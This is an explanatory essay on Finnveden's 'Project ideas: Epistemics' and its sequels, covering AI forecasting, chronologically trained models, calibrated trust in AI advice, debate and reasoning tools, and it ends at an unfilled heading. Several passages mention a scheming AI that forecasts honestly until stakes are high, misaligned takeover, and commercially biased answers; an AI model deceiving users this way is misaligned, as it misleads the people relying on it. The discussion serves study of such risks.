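# Lukas Finnveden's "Project ideas: Epistemics": using AI to improve how society reasons

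## The 2024 post and its case for acting early

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas: Epistemics*, a blog post from January 2024, lists projects for using AI to help people reach correct, well-considered beliefs while AI transforms the world. "Epistemics" means how people and institutions form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs tend to be. A society's epistemics include its newspapers' fact-checking, its finance ministry's forecasts and the way people pass on rumours.

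At the time, Finnveden worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he had previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought's page *Lukas Finnveden*. Forethought is a research organisation that hosts his series and has since written on the subject itself. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the ideas in the post, which is the third of five. The first, Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), introduces the series, and the second is about governing explosive technological growth. The fourth covers the rights of digital minds, and the fifth covers backup plans and cooperation between AIs.

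Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as an industrial revolution. Finnveden has in mind a world where it arrives within about ten years. The series mostly leaves alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) to others, and Finnveden thinks most of the projects would be worth doing even if aligned AI were guaranteed. The projects in the epistemics post fall into three groups: making AI better at finding the truth, getting people to use trustworthy AI advice and trust it to an appropriate degree, and limiting the use of AI to persuade people of falsehoods.

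### What AI could do for people's beliefs, and to them

Anyone who consults a human expert has to wonder whether career interests, politics or pride are influencing the advice. Finnveden hopes people could become far more confident of an AI's motives than they usually are of each other's, though he grants that this may take significant progress on alignment. They could then give hard investigations to an AI without having to repeat the work themselves.

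The investigations themselves would also get cheaper and more thorough. Society already tends to agree where the evidence is overwhelming, but on many of the questions that divide people, nobody has had the time or money to gather that much evidence. Finnveden expects cheap cognitive labour to make this possible for more questions.

AI may also make repeatable tests possible. A developer can train a model only on text from before a war and ask it to predict the outcome, which wouldn't work with a historian who already knows how the war ended. Researchers could vary the model's design, training or rules of thumb for reasoning, keep whatever predicts best, and apply it to other subjects. As an example of a final check, Finnveden suggests having AIs predict the events of 2030 from data that stops in 2020. Success on unseen questions would also support the other two hopes, since a system that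 keeps getting them right is probably reporting honestly and investigating well.

The harms on the list are closely related to the benefits. Finnveden expects AI to become significantly better than humans at persuasion, partly because a widely used system could learn from more conversations than any person has ever had. People's beliefs would then depend less on what is true and more on what the system's controllers want them to believe. A personal assistant that filters what its user sees is an obvious defence, but some people will ask their assistants to protect them from views that they find reprehensible and that may be correct. Some communities will press their members to do the same, and people shielded in this way might never change their minds again.

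The remaining harm is slower. Groups that wanted influence have so far had some need for accurate beliefs about the world. Finnveden admits the link was loose, since religions have spread and sometimes strengthened their adherents while positing many false beliefs. But if people can leave every important decision to AI, their own beliefs can deteriorate without them losing any power. He is unsure how much this pressure toward accuracy mattered in the past, but cannot rule out that it was important. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, a longer essay published through Forethought in August 2024, Finnveden attributes both this harm and one of the benefits to delegation becoming easy.

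He says less in his list about confusion that nobody intends. A 2026 Forethought article covers this, sorting AI's effects on epistemics into the good, the bad and the ugly. The "bad" effects can happen without anyone intending harm. Technology changes the world faster than people can follow, plausible but wrong text piles up in fields where checking is hard, and people who rely on AI get worse at thinking critically. The "ugly" effects are deliberate, and include propaganda at scale, attacks on the institutions people use to work out what is going on, and surveillance that makes some thoughts dangerous to voice. The two categories can be hard to separate. For example, a company that uses its profits as part of a model's training signal may bias the model's answers without anyone having planned it.

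### The argument for urgency

None of this shows that anyone should hurry. Future AI systems might sort out these problems better than people can now, and Finnveden calls this one of the best arguments for waiting. His answer, which he makes chiefly about the risk that a misaligned AI seizes power, runs as follows:

1. Very few people want an AI takeover, so most of the risk comes from people who underestimate the danger and make a mistake.
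2. Excellent and trusted advice on how likely misalignment is would prevent many of those mistakes.
3. AI could help to provide such advice, but by default that ability may arrive after the capabilities that create the danger.
4. It is therefore worth speeding up AI's ability to give good advice, relative to its more dangerous abilities.

This is a case of differential technology development, which means speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones. The post drew few public replies (Finnveden's LessWrong profile shows four comments), and he raises several of the strongest objections himself in footnotes.

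In the August essay, Finnveden calls the mistakes that could lead to takeover "unforced errors" and estimates how much they matter. If he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about takeover risk, his estimate of that risk would more than halve. This is a personal judgement about a world where people have such beliefs, and a project would only make that world somewhat more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10 per cent and would be 5 per cent if decision-makers judged it accurately. Raising the chance of accurate judgement by one percentage point would then reduce the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. Even that may overstate the project's effect, because a world whose leaders judge this risk well is probably better run in other ways too, which would account for some of the halving.

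People could also knowingly risk an AI takeover. In a footnote, Finnveden describes a race whose participants think the gap between winning and losing to a rival is about as large as the gap between losing and a takeover. He expects that a government aware of the danger would stop such a race within its own country. He is less sure about races between states, but is "decently optimistic" if everyone involved put the risk at 20 per cent or more.

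A toy calculation shows what that optimism depends on. Suppose two states each value winning at 100, losing at 50 and a takeover at 0, with even odds in a race. If both race at a 20 per cent risk of takeover, each can expect 0.8 × 75 = 60. If both wait until the technology is safe, each can expect 75. Waiting is clearly better for both, but at a perceived risk of 5 per cent it would be only slightly better (75 against about 71). Yet a state that races while the other waits can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80, so each still has a reason to cheat. With these numbers, cheating has a lower expected value than waiting only when the perceived risk exceeds 25 per cent. Accurate beliefs therefore make an agreement much more attractive, but somebody still has to enforce it. Finnveden also suggests that AI could help design treaties and monitoring.

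Shulman gave the fullest account of how good advice might prevent such mistakes in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast about doing good with a career. In his COVID-19 example, a local official who sees the first cases has a personal reason to play them down. But if an AI adviser that everyone knows to be honest recommends raising the alarm, following that advice becomes the safe choice for the official's career. Higher up, a politician who ignores public advice looks much worse to voters when things go wrong. The advice therefore works partly by changing who gets blamed, which is more plausible than leaders simply becoming wise.

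The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the sceptic's objections that some social questions may be unknowable without experiments, that people distrust even sources with excellent records, and that politics is about power. An opposition party, for example, might have asked its AI how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered the first objection by saying that some people already forecast and judge such questions better than others, so skill at them exists. The objection about power weakens Finnveden's argument less than it weakens the COVID story, because rivals who disagree about almost everything else still share an interest in avoiding a takeover.

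The problem of motivation is harder to dismiss. A commenter on Forethought's 2026 article suggests that most of the task may be getting people to try to understand things accurately at all, rather than use beliefs to show loyalty to a group. People who feel threatened, or who can no longer tell real evidence from fake, have less reason to try, and better advice does little for those who have stopped looking for it.

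An AI that advises on misalignment may itself be misaligned. Finnveden agrees that this is a reason to trust it less, but replies that its advice could still be useful while serious risk remains. Developers might have aligned systems at one level of capability and still worry about the next. Or people might trust an AI's usual behaviour, or its answers to questions they can spot-check, but still fear that it will suddenly turn on them.

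The reply about levels of capability is a good one. Spot-checks help less, because the answer to a question like "how likely is it that systems like you are misaligned?" is extremely hard to check. Commercial bias raises the same difficulty, even if the AI isn't scheming. In Shulman's example, a regulator asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets an answer that favors OpenAI.

Finnveden thinks AI's advice on a frightening new technology may come too late, because current methods learn best where results come back quickly and clearly. It seems plausible to him that inventing such a technology offers better feedback than analysing what to do about it. The August essay extends this into a contrast between "building" (coding, AI research, biotechnology) and "understanding" (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy). Building usually has better feedback and more precise mathematical models,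 divides more easily into specialised parts, and attracts less political bias, though he allows exceptions to all four.

Both Finnveden and Shulman think the advice will become technically possible. Finnveden expects that once general capabilities are high enough, it will be easy to apply them to such tasks, apart from some alignment problems. He worries about a delay around the time when transformative AI first appears. The case for urgency therefore depends on which comes first, and it would be much weaker if ordinary commercial progress produced good strategic advice in time.

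**Does better reasoning also speed up dangerous AI?** Finnveden prefers work on elicitation, which means getting a model to use its existing abilities for its users' purposes. A misaligned model could probably use its hidden abilities in a takeover attempt anyway, so eliciting them mostly helps humans, who learn what the model can do and can use it to supervise other AIs. He concedes that elicitation could also speed up AI research and so lead to more capable models. But he calls that effect indirect, and thinks that fairly straightforward scaling and tinkering can produce dangerous models with or without better reasoning. He would also focus the work on neglected areas such as forecasting rather than coding. The argument's weak point is its assumption that reasoning doesn't limit the speed of AI research, because AI systems' judgement will matter more to that speed as they do more of the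 research themselves.

### Why early choices might last

The other half of the case is path dependence, meaning that early choices or events make some later outcomes hard to reverse. One source is entrenched views. If a society's epistemics get bad enough, people may lack the judgement to recognise a better method, and may pick whichever method lets them keep their opinions. Finnveden thinks the danger is greatest in ethics and other parts of philosophy, where there are few outside standards of correctness. Someone who has deliberated badly may sincerely approve of how they did it.

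Some of the tools he proposes could make this worse, as he notes in a footnote that credits Fin Moorhouse. One is an AI that knows a user's opinions and searches them for contradictions. Suppose a user believes that an agency faked its data, and also that independent laboratories confirmed the data. When the tool points out the conflict, the user can resolve it by dropping the accusation or by deciding that the laboratories are part of the deception. Someone who starts from a few wrong but firmly held beliefs could end up with a more extreme worldview. Finnveden offers no specific fix, but he generally advises testing whether reasoning tools help people answer difficult questions. A tool that only made people more consistent could fail such a test.

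Forethought argues more broadly that both good and bad epistemics reinforce themselves. The better people's tools and information are, the more easily they can see what would improve their reasoning. The article cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of good epistemics reinforcing themselves, and cults that make members cut off doubting friends and relatives as an example of bad ones doing so. AI adds more feedback loops, since developers train new models partly on what older models wrote, so errors can carry over, and early systems shape what users expect and what companies find they can sell.

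Forethought also describes two forces that work against such spirals. It takes human effort to keep degrading a society's epistemics, and doing so provokes opposition. People and institutions also adapt to new tricks. AI could weaken both forces, because automated labour makes sustained effort easier and AI changes things faster than people adapt. Forethought concludes that much better or much worse epistemics than in the past are "decently likely". The mechanism is plausible, but a few hand-picked episodes are thin evidence for it, since they cannot show how often such spirals escalate rather than die out. In a footnote, Forethought also allows that downward spirals may be more pronounced than upward ones.

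Finnveden's next source of path dependence is reputation. Trust takes years to earn, so an institution that people will rely on later may need to start building its record now. Whoever fills a niche first may also keep a semi-permanent advantage. This advantage can be harmful, and Forethought's list of bad effects includes early, imperfect systems that people go on trusting after better ones appear.

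The third source is what Finnveden calls a veil of ignorance, the period before people know which side of a controversy AI methods will support. For example, two parties might disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, each 70 per cent sure that it is right. If they are asked to defer to an AI policy analyst that gets such questions right 90 per cent of the time, each can expect a 66 per cent chance of a favourable verdict (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so both have reason to agree. Once the verdict is out, the losing party has a strong incentive to deny that the analyst is reliable.

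Some of that denial would be reasonable. Suppose the losing party had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the analyst was right nine times in ten and a 50 per cent chance that it was only guessing. It would have put the chance of an unfavourable verdict at 34 per cent if the analyst was good and 50 per cent if it was guessing. After an unfavourable verdict, an honest party should therefore lower its confidence that the analyst is good from 50 to about 40 per cent. This is why agreement in advance works best when the parties have also tested the analyst on questions where neither has a stake.

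Finnveden notes an exception. People may distrust a new method from the start if it resembles an old one that has already given them unwelcome answers. In 2024, people already had some idea of what AI would say, and Finnveden could cite the familiar complaint that a model would write a poem about Biden but not one about Trump. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman worries that once people fully know what AI will say, a society that could have excellent AI advice might suppress it because some of its members find the knowledge uncomfortable.

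## Improving AI forecasts and answers to hard questions

Finnveden's first group of projects applies differential technology development to AI by developing sooner the abilities that help people answer important questions. He would do this mostly through elicitation rather than by making models more capable.

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict share prices. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only the predicted prices. More training could improve the predictions without teaching the developers anything more. Elicitation would mean drawing out the AI's hypotheses.

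In practice, drawing out a model's existing skills is hard to separate from teaching it new ones, since training it to forecast may do both. Finnveden expects, though not with full confidence, that such work will leave models with somewhat fewer capabilities that people can't elicit, because models already pick up some understanding of politics and strategy from their general training.

### Choosing projects that will last

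Making today's models reason a bit better is easy, but Finnveden expects much of that work to be irrelevant within a couple of years. He therefore looks for projects that pass two tests. The first is based on what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", the repeated finding that general methods that use more computation outperform systems built around human knowledge. A way of turning computing power into large amounts of training data passes this test, while a program that walks a model through an expert's checklist probably fails, because a stronger model may not need the checklist.

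The second test is whether industry will do the work anyway. Companies already have huge incentives to build AI agents that can work for longer, so Finnveden would leave that to them. He thinks that automatically writing and resolving forecasting questions passes both tests, although in 2024 he worried that models weren't quite good enough to make it easy.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting suits this kind of work because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In the system Finnveden imagines, one AI writes questions about tomorrow's newspaper, and other AIs give a probability for each possible answer. The next day, another AI reads the newspaper and records the answers. Researchers then score the forecasts, keep the models and ways of reasoning that did best, and test them again on new questions in case they were only lucky.

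The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. For one yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

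q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p = q. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25. But the 0.7 forecast scores 0.49 whenever the event does not happen, so it takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck.

### Forecasting the past

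Past-casting tests a forecaster on past events whose outcomes it hasn't seen, which is faster than waiting for future events. The simplest version takes a model whose training data stops at a known date and asks it to predict events from the months since.

The main difficulty is leakage, where information from after the cutoff reaches the model. Forecasters do better if they can read the news, but websites update old articles, and the updates can reveal the result. To prevent this, Halawi and colleagues, whose work the August essay describes, allowed only a few websites with reliable dates, so their system couldn't use most of the web. Researchers could also look for a page in older copies of the web or ask an AI to guess its date. Dating an old page too late is fairly harmless, because it only leaves the model a little less to read.

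Finnveden's more ambitious idea is to train a model on text in date order. A developer could save a copy at each date, and each copy would have been trained only on text written up to then. Developers normally shuffle their data, though, and nobody knew whether training in order would make models worse. It might even make them better, because a model that is always predicting text newer than its earlier training data can't rely as much on memorisation. Finnveden wanted small trials early, since a company has to choose the order before it starts an expensive training run.

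Models trained only on old text now exist. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, each only on text available by a given date, and some of them matched or beat BERT, a widely used older model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added a version that follows instructions and was trained on nothing written after 1999, so it can be tested on more than two decades of later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces a model with a much earlier cutoff and describes others, including a family that Göttlich and colleagues trained with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

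Later information can leak into a model's training data even when the cutoff is very old. Levine and colleagues' model has an intended cutoff of 1930, but it correctly identifies the US president in 1936. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained a model on London texts from 1800 to 1875, and it sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

These models are also small. Its developers compare the 1999 model with systems of roughly two or three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far below the current frontier, and accept that restricting the data limits performance. Finnveden wanted a competent model that had seen nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. Models with such cutoffs now exist but lack that competence, and a way of reasoning that helps a weak model may not help a strong one. For the longest gaps, he expected to need mostly synthetic text, but the modern model that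 wrote it could include knowledge from after the cutoff.

### From next week to the next decade

The decisions that Finnveden cares about depend on events years away, where there is little feedback. His plan is to work up to them:

1. **Short horizons, such as tomorrow's news.** There is enough data here to train models directly, even if they learn rules of thumb that nobody can put into words.
2. **Medium horizons of one to twelve months.** Data is scarcer, so researchers tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they do, and teach models the strategies that work best.
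3. **Long horizons of more than a year.** There are no results to train on in time, so people have to judge the reasoning, using what they learned from the medium-range experiments.

The last step only works if people can understand those lessons. A lesson like "arguments from analogy tend to do badly" could carry over to a ten-year forecast. If a 100,000-word prompt happened to improve six-month forecasts, it would be much harder to know whether to trust it for a ten-year one.

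Finnveden would also have a team try to make the AI's medium-range advice as subtly misleading as possible. If people accept terrible forecasts from it, they should assume that a scheming AI could fool them about the long term too. Good average accuracy wouldn't rule out such deception, because a scheming AI could forecast honestly until the stakes were high enough.

### How good AI forecasters are now

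AI has improved quickly at short-range forecasting. The boldest claim came in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored competitions. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of how well AI systems predict future events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices.

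The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and got a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for entries from Google DeepMind and xAI were 0.14 to 0.16. None of these differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

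Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters made them in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute itself says its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

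Good Judgment's complaint about copying may matter more. ForecastBench gives its forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

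Dominus also looked at ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the leading entries. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, they scored 51.5 when they weren't given the market price and 68.1 when they were. Giving the market price as the forecast would have scored about 71. These results are a problem for Finnveden's purposes, because many of the strategic questions he wants answered have no market price.

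The forecasting website Metaculus better addresses the complaint about old human forecasts, because its professionals compete live. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined these and compared them with the forecasts of a team of ten bots, chosen for their results on other questions.

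For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18 per cent lower than the professionals', in relative terms. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, so two equally good teams would be expected to differ by at least this much about 94 per cent of the time.

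In July, before these two results came out, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that people were still well ahead of AI. The best AI systems are now about level with very good human forecasters on short-range questions about public events. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and the professionals aren't the same people as Good Judgment's superforecasters. The questions also resolve within months, so the results don't cover longer-range forecasting.

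### The forecasts decision-makers need

Forecasts of what will probably happen are useful, but Finnveden would prefer conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if people take a particular action, such as a government adopting a policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new benchmark was months away.

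Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose that companies may or may not pause the training of a dangerous model, and that the chance of a serious accident is as follows:

| | If they pause | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs have appeared | 20% | 30% |
| No warning signs | 2% | 3% |

Pausing cuts the risk by a third whether or not there are warning signs. Suppose that warning signs appear half the time, and that companies pause in 80 per cent of cases with warning signs and 20 per cent of cases without. Accidents will then follow 16.4 per cent of pauses and 8.4 per cent of decisions to carry on. Both figures are correct conditional forecasts, but a minister who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that pausing causes accidents.

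A causal forecast has to separate the effect of the pause from the reasons for it. One way to do this is to forecast each combination of circumstances separately, as the table does. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI could forecast them all for the cost of the computing. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would still go wrong if it left out a circumstance that mattered.

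Such forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, but it is not yet clear how well skill in the game carries over to politics.

Finnveden most needs good forecasts of AI progress, and forecasters have a poor record on it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander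 reports that earlier that summer, top human and AI forecasters had given this a 5 per cent chance of happening within the year.

Part of the trouble may be that forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, a habit that works well elsewhere. According to Wilson, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters do this "since the world changes slowly most of the time". Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he put them halfway between the faster recent trend and the older one, and the faster trend continued.

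Forecasts of AI progress have been both too slow and too fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the median forecasts in one survey about 2025 were mostly close, though the forecast for one cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that actual progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They later raised that estimate to 75 per cent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work at AI companies. Forecasters may therefore need to predict faster gains in test scores but be more cautious about what those scores mean in practice, so telling them to expect everything sooner wouldn't be enough.

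### Has industry done the work already?

AI forecasts have already improved considerably, at least for ordinary short-range questions, and start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen now sell them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought language models were close to matching the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, but he could point to public results from the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where AI agents held five of the top ten places.

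The advantage from specialised work also seems short-lived. In November, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialised systems. This supports Finnveden's warning, since a charity that spent 2024 building a slightly better forecasting bot would get little benefit from it now.

Testing looks like a better use of charitable money. The forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts, for example, but a customer has no good way to tell whether these are as accurate as the ordinary ones. A company has less reason to publish a test it might fail, or to wait five years to find out whether its long-range forecasts were accurate.

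### Questions nobody can score

Finnveden wants AI to help with philosophical questions, including which digital minds deserve moral consideration and when people should stop deliberating and commit to their views. No event will show that an answer to these questions was right. Contested policy questions often involve value judgements too, so evidence could settle only the factual parts.

Finnveden's main hope is to find ways of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then apply them to questions whose answers are unknown. This seems most promising for the factual parts of a dispute. It is much less clear that a method that predicts elections well is any good at ethics, and there may be no way to find out. He also suggests tools to help people reason for themselves. One would make vague claims precise, and another would imitate people of different ideologies well enough to show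 a user how they would respond to an argument. He would also train AI to spot manipulative arguments.

Debate is a more direct approach. It is a form of scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't check unaided. Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each AI can point out the other's false claims, which the judge might miss, and has an incentive to do so. For this to work, truth has to be easier to defend than falsehood, even when the judge already has strong opinions.

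*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment on whether AI debate helps people judge if a claim is true. People first recorded whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. Some then questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides over three rounds, with sources to cite. Others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned side. Everyone then judged the claim again. Debate helped people judge the claims, as the title indicates.

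The setup favoured debate, however, because the single adviser had to defend its assigned side even if that side was false. The experiment therefore doesn't show that debate beats one AI that is trying to be honest. The experimenters also needed to know which claims were true to mark the answers. People disagreed about those claims, but the evidence was good enough to settle them, which it often isn't in philosophy.

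This limitation will matter more as AI takes over the work of building such tools. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong ones quickly, and building them will eventually stop being the hard part. A tool could then drift away from the truth without anyone noticing. For example, an automated developer might keep adjusting a policy adviser to make it more convincing to its users. Errors in the adviser's forecasts of next month's inflation would soon show up in its scores, but if it were advising on the moral status of digital minds, users might become more satisfied as its answers got worse.

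## Getting AI advice used and appropriately trusted

Finnveden's second group of projects aims to get people to trust AI as much as it deserves, which may be more or less than they do now. People can lose out by ignoring accurate advice as well as by believing inaccurate advice. Suppose half of a minister's questions are about inflation and half are about foreign elections. Alone, the minister would judge 70 per cent of each correctly, while an AI would be right on 90 per cent of the inflation questions and 55 per cent of the election questions. Most of the benefit comes from knowing when to trust the AI, because following it on everything would raise the minister's accuracy only to 72.5 per cent, while following it only on inflation would raise it to 80 per cent.

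### How outsiders could check an AI

One idea is for the model to attach a long justification to each answer. If the justification is solid enough, the model's motives matter less, just as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Ideally, a reader could check each step separately and the conclusion would follow, though Finnveden allows that this may be infeasible. It looks especially hard for policy questions, where a model could mislead a reader even if every step checked out. For example, it could cite five real studies that found minimum wages reduced employment, describe each one correctly, and leave out the studies that found otherwise.

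A company could also disclose how it trained the model, so that outsiders can look for sources of bias. If training only teaches a model to imitate data, the company would mainly need to disclose the data, which is valuable and far too large for anyone to check. Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a short list of written principles, makes disclosure easier because outsiders can read the list. For internet text, a company could describe how it collected and filtered the data. These disclosures still don't prove that the model behaves as intended, since a company can publish excellent principles and train a model that breaks them.

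Outsiders may also doubt that the company is telling the truth. Finnveden suggests good whistleblower policies and third-party auditors, plus technical checks on the computing used for training when the stakes are high, such as between rival states. An organisation that can train its own models can rely less on trust by repeating the key experiments or even a whole training run. But someone who lacks the technical background or the time may never be able to judge the evidence, and has to rely on the model's track record or on people they trust.

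Most people will therefore rely on others to judge whether an AI can be trusted. Finnveden proposes working out what abilities government auditors, opposition parties and allied countries need to check a company's main claims, and urging them to develop those abilities. In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, he similarly proposes a norm that as many people as possible should have a technically capable institution they trust to check AI that produces new knowledge. Institutions with different politics could all inspect one central project, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether their answers agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if all the AIs had learned from the same internet text, since they could share its mistakes. He also calls for openness about how AI systems reach their results and for as little censorship of those results as possible.

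It isn't obvious which of these measures would persuade anyone. Finnveden proposes describing possible futures to government staff, AI researchers, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans, then asking how far they would trust the AIs in each one and why. If people are good at noticing when AI is reliable, developers can concentrate on making it reliable. If people trust it too much, someone needs to give them reasons to be sceptical. He warns that people will find it hard to predict their reactions from such rough descriptions, especially when those reactions depend on what everyone else thinks. He thinks a much better test is to adopt a measure and see whether it builds trust and whether it would really stop the organisation from misleading outsiders. An official-looking badge, for example, could build trust without preventing the organisation from misleading people.

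### An AI GiveWell and an AI budget office

Finnveden would base new institutions on ones that people already trust. GiveWell, which recommends charities, publishes its research in enough detail for critics to check. An organisation that used frontier AI for literature reviews and modelling could do the same for many more subjects. However, GiveWell studies a small number of charities closely, while an AI-based organisation would publish far more than its critics could read, so they would check a smaller share of its work.

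His other model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to rely less on the president's Office of Management and Budget. Finnveden thinks it has been fairly successful, citing a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that its forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals and none disagreed. A similar agency could use frontier AI to advise on policy. The government would then depend less on AI companies' advisers, and the advice would be less likely to favour the party in power. Like the rest of the case for acting early, this plan depends on people agreeing to set up the agency before they know what it will conclude.

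Alternatively, the government could require its AI systems to be neutral and honest and set up a non-partisan body to verify that they are. The United States has adopted something like this requirement but has not set up such a body. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It left the detailed guidance to the Office of Management and Budget, the office that Congress had wanted to rely on less. The president's staff might apply the standard fairly, but the opposition has little reason to assume they will. Finnveden's idea of neutrality accepts that some true answers will favour one side, but requires a model to be equally willing to give a straight answer whichever side the evidence favours.

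Independent bodies could also certify that AI systems are truthful. Finnveden refers to *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Owain Evans and others, which proposes institutions to evaluate AI systems before and after release. The paper suggests requiring systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that the system should have recognised as likely to be false. Evaluators then wouldn't have to prove that the system meant to deceive anyone.

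The essay for Forethought adds that evaluators could publish estimates of what share of a model's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and report whether the model becomes evasive when a question touches its developer's commercial interests. They could also test whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related matters with the AI. If people get systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them even if each of its statements is true. Such a test could catch the selective use of studies in the minimum-wage example, provided the evaluators know the right answers.

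### Tools for reasoning

Finnveden also proposes tools that would point out when users demand stronger evidence for claims they dislike, or supply relevant statistics as users read. If a user's estimate might be too close to the first number they saw, a tool could suggest a very different starting point.

In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), Benjamin Todd similarly proposed founding organisations that use AI to improve forecasting and decision-making. Todd, who also credits Carl Shulman with the idea, argued that such an organisation would become more useful as AI improved, and so could help most when decisions were hardest and most rushed. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for twelve weeks of work on prototypes, and possible help starting new organisations.

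Finnveden gave input on Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which describes five tools in more detail. One would add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and another would highlight manipulative phrasing as people read. The other three would show how reliable a public figure's past statements were, test AI models for bias and flattery, and trace a claim back to its original evidence. The bias test would change only the company or ideology named in a question and check whether the model's answer changed. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes these in a wider set of tools, some of them for planning, negotiation and monitoring agreements.

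Such tools are cheaper per reader when many readers share the cost. Forethought estimates that checking a social media post and writing a note costs between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Highlighting manipulative phrasing for one person could take 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per hour of reading, which would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Forethought expects adoption to be a harder problem than cost, because the tools help most when many people use them and most people won't go looking for them. It suggests building them into platforms that people already use, or giving them to experts on whom others rely. Sources with bad records would also have a reason to attack the ratings or create rival tools.

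### The test on X

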